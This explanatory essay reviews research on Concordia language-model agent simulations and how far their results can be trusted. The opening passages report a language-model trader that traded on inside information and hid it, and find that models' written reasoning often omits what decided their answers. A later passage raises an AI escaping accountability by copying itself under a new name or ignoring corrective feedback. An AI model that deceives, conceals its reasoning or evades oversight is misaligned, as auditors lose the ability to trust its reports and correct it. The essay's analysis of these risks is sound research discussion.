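Concordia agents could also do real work, for instance as assistants. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggested in 2023 that these agents would be easier to supervise than other AI systems because so much of their processing is in plain English. They discuss an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model playing a trader at a financial firm traded illegally on inside information and hid it. If the agent's steps were recorded, an auditor might find the one where it failed to recall its instruction to obey the law. The designer could then add a safeguard, such as having the agent draft several plans and criticise each on legal and moral grounds. People who can't program could also read and change the agent's instructions.

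The authors write that the social skills of such agents could make them safe and keep them in line with current cultural norms. But in a footnote they warn that powerful agents of this kind would not necessarily be safer than powerful agents that choose actions by their consequences. That warning seems right to me, since an agent that asks what a person like it would do can still get a bad answer, as the trader did.

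An auditor can trust the record to show what the language model read before it acted, but not why it acted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested written reasoning by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and neither was running in Concordia, but the result shows that a model can write plausible reasoning that leaves out what decided its answer.

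Leibo and colleagues' own theory gives a reason to expect this. They describe patients who have had surgery to disconnect the two hemispheres of the brain. When the right hemisphere prompts an action, the left hemisphere, which handles speech, confidently makes up a reason for it. Healthy people also act on implicit norms without noticing and justify their actions later. If language models resemble people in this respect, the norms built into their weights will influence what they do without appearing in any log.

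Concordia offers a better way to check why an agent acted than reading the log. If the log suggests that Alice bought a round because she hates quarrels, a researcher can delete the line about quarrels and rerun the scene twenty times. If she keeps buying drinks, that line was not the reason.

### Living with disagreement

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want, which raises the question of whose wishes should count. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) think much of the field relies on an unstated assumption that reasonable people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on one ethics. They call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence. Their main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should aim for what humanity would want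 if we knew more and thought faster.

The paper instead assumes that the disagreements will last. Many have survived centuries of education and argument. Societies still hold together because courts, parliaments and everyday manners let people live alongside others whose values they reject. The paper's title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt from very different patches.

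They draw four recommendations from this. AI systems should know more about the setting they are in, communities should be able to adjust the systems they use, and the systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval. Authority over them should be divided among users, developers, platforms and regulators. A rude joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant and unacceptable from technical support, so a single standard for both would make one worse. The authors present all this as their own opinion, not Google DeepMind's.

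Yudkowsky's side has a serious reply, which is that courts can restrain people partly because no individual is stronger than everyone else combined, and a very powerful AI might be. The authors take this danger seriously and want strong institutions that stop any person, group or AI from gaining overwhelming power. In case an AI can manipulate or ignore the feedback meant to correct it, they say the feedback should be decentralised and should grow stronger under attack, but they don't explain how to build that.

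Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, apply the same approach to the legal status of AI. They set aside whether an AI is conscious and ask which rights and duties it would be useful to give it. The law already gives some things rights or duties without requiring them to be conscious. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owner is out of reach. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to recognize its place in the lives of the local Māori people.

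The ship is their model for an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. A court could seize the AI's money or shut down its software, and the law could require such agents to hold capital or insurance in advance. An AI might escape by copying itself under a new name, so the authors conclude that institutions would have to make changing identity artificially difficult.

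One of their arguments fits awkwardly with the rest of their work. They cite the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who argue that AIs with property can be deterred because they have something to lose. Deterrence works on an agent that weighs consequences, but an agent that asks what something like it usually does might ignore the threat, unless it had learned that AIs in its position pay their debts.

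## What have the experiments found, and how far can they be trusted?

When Vezhnevets and his co-authors released Concordia in 2023, they also proposed a way to judge its results. If simulated villagers share more of their catch once they start to gossip, for example, the researchers would treat this as a prediction that gossip has the same effect in real villages. The best test is to measure whether it does. The measurements have to be new, because a modeller can adjust a simulation until it fits old ones, and the language model may have read about them. Agreement with established theory is also evidence, but much weaker.

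They also recommend measuring algorithmic fidelity, which is how closely a language model's answers match those of real people when it is given their background. Researchers have to measure it again for every new question, since a model that answers like real pensioners on taxes may still get their views on vaccines wrong. The amount of evidence needed depends on how the results will be used, and setting a policy requires more than choosing which pilot study to run.

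Simulations that use language models have problems that older ones didn't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. A language model is trained on many papers about this game, so its choices may reflect the papers and be poor evidence of how people play. The model may also portray members of a group, especially a minority, as stereotypes.

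Outside critics think few researchers meet such a standard. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies in which language models simulated interacting people. They asked whether the evidence suited the model's purpose, came from human data and held up over repeated runs. Many studies relied on behaviour that merely looked plausible, or on measures only loosely tied to the mechanism they were meant to explain. Language models may even make validation harder, because a modeller can check a written rule about fishing nets against real fishers but can't read an agent's rules off a neural network. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a field that still has no agreed way to validate its simulations and may use them in high-stakes areas too early.

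Larooij and Törnberg searched the literature in March 2025, before the four main Concordia experiments that Vezhnevets co-authored were published. One of these experiments tests how AI agents themselves behave, while the other three use agents as stand-ins for people, which requires more justification.

### Cooperating with strangers

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Concordia Contest, held at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Twenty-five teams submitted a final agent. All the agents ran on the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams could compete only on the code around it, such as the agent's memory and the questions the agent answers before acting.

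The organisers wrote five mixed-motive situations, in which the parties' interests only partly conflict. Friends choose a pub, merchants haggle over fruit, workers decide whether to strike, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. As in Melting Pot, the agents had to deal with strangers. In "resident" mode, a few outsiders join a majority made up of copies of the submitted agent, to test whether a selfish newcomer can exploit the group. In "visitor" mode, the submitted agent is in the minority and has to work out the others' habits. The final tests used 14 scenarios the teams had never seen.

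The average score was 0.43, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline agent. Several participants said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so they had probably tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios. The organisers caught this by holding other scenarios back, which applies the 2023 paper's rule about new data to AI agents.

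Smith and colleagues labelled each setting in advance with the skills it required, which was good practice. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where agents needed to persuade others, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. But five settings are too few to separate the effects of these skills. Every setting except haggling has the label "persuasion", and only the reality show has "convention following". The apparent weakness in persuasion may therefore come from something else that sets haggling apart, such as its simple arithmetic.

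Agents that did well with one group of unfamiliar players didn't necessarily do well with another. When the five best agents and the baseline then played one another, the agent that had ranked first against the organisers' characters came last on the main rating, behind the baseline, though it came fourth under three other ranking methods. The winner had previously ranked fourth.

Some of the agents' problems were more basic than poor social skills. In one haggling scene, a merchant named Maeve tells a customer she paid two coins apiece for her bruised apples, then offers them for one and a half and soon drops to one and a quarter. A summary of the scene written by a language model praised her "pragmatic agreement". Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce relevant text, so the scores partly measure whether a small model could keep track of the task.

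The contest ran from September to November 2024, so the 0.43 figure is no guide to what agents can do in late 2026. The corruption study used newer models in Concordia but didn't test cooperation with strangers. The contest's code and scenarios are public, so a researcher could repeat the contest with a current model. The result would still apply only to text-based situations in which a second language model decides what happens and a third helps score the outcome.

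### Handbags and first dates

In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) asked how objects become status symbols. They think people want what they see others like them wearing and admiring. This follows from the theory of appropriateness, in which people learn what to do from precedent. The usual explanation is instead that a Rolex impresses people because a poor person can't afford one.

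One experiment simulated 50 residents of Los Angeles for five days, using the model Gemma 3 27B. Every day the agents bid in a market that sold food, gadgets, clothes and accessories, from street tacos to Chanel handbags. In the social version, they then went on first dates. Each agent learned of one item its date was wearing, and the pair talked for 80 turns. The comparison version had no dates. The researchers ran each version ten times.

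| Version | Status goods as a share of purchases | Status goods as a share of bids |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 21% | 12% |
| Dates | 35% | 31% |
| Dates, with prices fixed | 48% | 45% |
| No dates, invented brands | 18% | 19% |
| Dates, invented brands | 29% | 33% |

Dates clearly made these agents buy more status goods, but it is less clear why. The dates let agents see what others wore, but also meant that their own clothes would be seen. Language models are trained on text in which people dress up for dates, so an agent might buy a better jacket even if it had never seen anyone else's. The team could separate the two explanations by running dates on which nobody's clothes are described.

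In the ordinary market, a 1% higher price for a Labubu, a collectible doll, went with 1.45% more sales, whereas most goods sold less at higher prices. The agents may have wanted the doll because it was expensive, or it may have become expensive because they wanted it. To separate these explanations, the team ran a fixed-price version that held all prices at their starting level, and demand for status goods went up. Cross and colleagues conclude that social contagion, not the cost of the signal, drives demand.

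That goes too far, because even at its starting price a Chanel handbag costs much more than a T-shirt and can show that its owner is rich. The control does rule out the narrower idea that agents want things because the prices are rising. The extra purchases need no special explanation, since people usually buy more of something when its price can't rise.

The invented brands, such as the "Auric Meridian Watch", were meant to rule out the explanation that the model was just reproducing the prestige of Rolexes from its training data. The effect persisted, which is good evidence against that explanation. But the invented goods had similar prices and advertising text to the real ones, and their names sound expensive. The training data also covers fashion and status in general. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a seemingly emergent pattern may be reproduced from published research, and changing the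 brand names doesn't rule that out.

Cross and colleagues place their results fairly low on the 2023 scale of evidence. They say the results agree with earlier theory and known human behaviour, acknowledge some contamination, and leave forecasting new behaviour to future work. Some of the agreement with theory is in the direction of an effect but not its size. When the price of food rose 1%, purchases fell 3%, while in real markets they usually fall less than 1%.

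The researchers emphasize the Labubu more because the real craze for it took off in 2025, after most of the model's training data was collected. But this result is far from forecasting a trend. The researchers put the doll in the shop because they already knew about the craze, a Beanie Baby went from $9 to $200 in the same run, and the most expensive item differed between runs.

The same paper contains a testable prediction. The team created a second population of agents from Kerala, in India, and had both groups choose a colour for their social media banner. More than 70% of the Kerala agents' choices were green, even without social contact. That might reflect a real preference or only the model's idea of Kerala, and a survey there could show which. The agents' preference for cow's milk in coffee matches an Indian survey, but a stereotype would produce the same result.

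### Turning pegs for five dollars

Matyas and colleagues could compare their results with data from real people, although the data were decades old. In a famous 1959 experiment, participants spent a long time turning pegs and then agreed to tell the next person that the task was fun. Those paid $1 for the lie later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20.

Leon Festinger explained this by the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. A dollar is a poor excuse for lying, so people reduce the conflict by deciding the task wasn't so bad. Elliot Aronson thought this happens only when the conflict threatens people's view of themselves as decent and competent. Daryl Bem thought no discomfort was needed, because people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as they would infer someone else's.

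The team gave each theory its own decision logic, which is a sequence of questions. Festinger's version looks for contradictions among the agent's attitudes, beliefs and behaviour and picks a way to resolve them. A "minimal" agent used the same model, Gemma 2, with no decision logic. The team raised the payments to $5 and $200 to allow for inflation. It also simulated two other experiments. In one, people choose one of two products to take home. In the other, they expect to eat a worm but then get the chance to measure it instead.

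| Measure | Real people | Festinger | Aronson | Bem | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of pegs, small payment | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Enjoyment of pegs, large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| Rise in rating of chosen product, hard choice | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Rise in rating of chosen product, easy choice | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.5 | 0.02 |
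| Ate the worm after expecting to | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |
| Ate the worm with a choice from the start | 0% | 22% | 20% | 8% | 0% |

With 50 runs per condition, all three theories reproduced the direction of the human results, and the minimal agent did not. But the researchers reached this result by revising the simulations until they worked. In early runs, agents enjoyed turning pegs and treated it as meditation, so the team gave them a memory of finding the task "tedious and somewhat boring", and memories that $5 was a very small amount and $200 a generous one. Some agents objected to consumer technology or distrusted the companies behind the product ratings, so the team gave them a memory of having no ethical concerns. One agent facing the worm complained that the study broke research ethics rules.

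The obvious objection is circularity, because a simulation that researchers adjust until it gives the known answer can't confirm that answer. Larooij and Törnberg cite John von Neumann's remark that he could fit an elephant with four parameters, meaning that a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost anything. Matyas and colleagues had much more to adjust, since they could change any English sentence in the simulation. They even told the Festinger agent that people usually rationalise what they have done instead of reversing it, which is close to telling it the result.

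They defend the tuning as part of the method. Psychological theories leave out conditions that the original experimenters took for granted, such as participants who trust the laboratory and put up with a dull job, and each repair to the simulation reveals one of these conditions. They claim only that the theories are sufficient to produce the effects under the stated conditions, and don't claim to match the size of the effects in real people.

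This is a reasonable defence of a modest claim. The minimal agent had the same inserted memories but didn't show the effects, so the decision logics contributed something. But researchers can't use this method to tell a hidden condition of human psychology from a quirk of Gemma 2. For example, the agents did not reliably regard $200 as a lot of money, which isn't evidence about people in 1959. The complaints about capitalism may also be a quirk, since some agents in the status-goods study, which ran on a later Gemma model, brought up "late-stage capitalism" on a first date.

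The authors also write that when an effect fails to appear, the setting may be at fault rather than the theory. That is sometimes true, but a researcher who always gives this explanation can never find a theory wrong. All three rival theories passed, so the results give no reason to prefer one over the others.

A fairer test would be to tune the agents on two of the experiments and run the third without changing anything. Better still, a psychologist could test one of the repairs on real people. If the simulation is right, the small payment should have little or no effect on participants who treat peg-turning as meditation. Matyas and colleagues want their simulations to lead to experiments of this kind. They also say they still need to check systematically whether rewording the prompts changes the results, a check the 2023 paper had already recommended.

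### Too much alike

A simulation can roughly reproduce a group's behaviour without reproducing that of its individual members. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) showed this by repeating a large experiment in which people had played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Two neighbours who cooperated earned 7 points each. A player who betrayed a cooperating neighbour earned 10, and the neighbour earned nothing.

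The team tried nine language models, which cooperated at very different rates, and continued with a version of Llama 4 because it came closest to the human average. The agents' cooperation fell at first and then levelled off, as people's had. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated 37% of the time on average and agents 29%, but the standard deviation between individuals was 17 percentage points for people and only 7 for agents. On an uneven network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, the spread was nearly the same, at 16 points for people and 15 for agents. When the neighbours changed every round, the agents again varied much less than people did, on both kinds of network.

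The agents also responded to their neighbours' previous choices differently from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made some of the fluctuations more lifelike, but it didn't correct this difference. The difference matters for the status-goods study because its main results are totals and averages, which could look right even if the individual shoppers didn't behave like real people in Los Angeles.

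Simulations with language models often show too little variety. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review by Wu and colleagues in which most of the studies that measured variation in behaviour found less of it than in human populations. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did not use Concordia, whose agents have detailed backstories. According to a comparison in *Persona Generators*, such backstories increase variety somewhat, but not nearly enough.

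In that study, Vezhnevets, Paglieri and their co-authors used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites a program with a language model and keeps the versions that score best. They applied it to the code that writes descriptions of simulated people. Each version of the code produced 25 people for a given setting, who then answered a questionnaire about it. Versions scored well if the answers were spread widely. One of the six measures was coverage, roughly the share of the space of possible answers that lies close to at least one simulated person. On ten new questionnaires, the best evolved program scored 0.82 for coverage, compared with 0.49 for Concordia's own generator and 0.73 for a random sample from Nemotron Personas, a dataset based on US population statistics.

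Simulated people who answered at random might also give widely varied answers, so the team compared 100 simulated people from each method with 1,000 real responses to a Big Five personality questionnaire. The evolved program's people covered 63% of the human range, compared with 52% for Nemotron, 44% for Concordia's own generator, and 28% for a method that gave the model only a name. The extra variety was mostly realistic, since 98% of the evolved program's people fell within the range of real answers.

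Of the three studies that simulate people, this one comes closest to the 2023 standard, because the human answers were not used to build the program. The test was still fairly easy. A language model wrote the training questionnaires using four examples, one of which was the Big Five questionnaire, so its format was familiar. The real answers came from an online personality test, whose users are not a representative sample of any population. The comparison also doesn't test algorithmic fidelity, since a simulated population could have the right overall spread of personalities even if its plumbers gave the answers that real nurses give.

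Answering a questionnaire is also easier than behaving like a person. The team put its simulated people in a car crash caused by a distracted driver. The people generated by older methods stayed polite and cooperative even when their cars were badly damaged, while some of those generated by the evolved program got angry. This looks like an improvement, but the team acknowledges that nobody yet has a reliable way to measure variety in free text.

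This may be enough for a company testing a health app, which wants to find the unusual users who could break the app and doesn't much mind if they are overrepresented. But someone forecasting a vote needs the right number of each kind of person. The paper suggests that a researcher could start with a varied population and pick people from it in the right proportions. That can't supply the 37% of the human range that is still missing, and the researcher would have to survey real people first to learn the right proportions.
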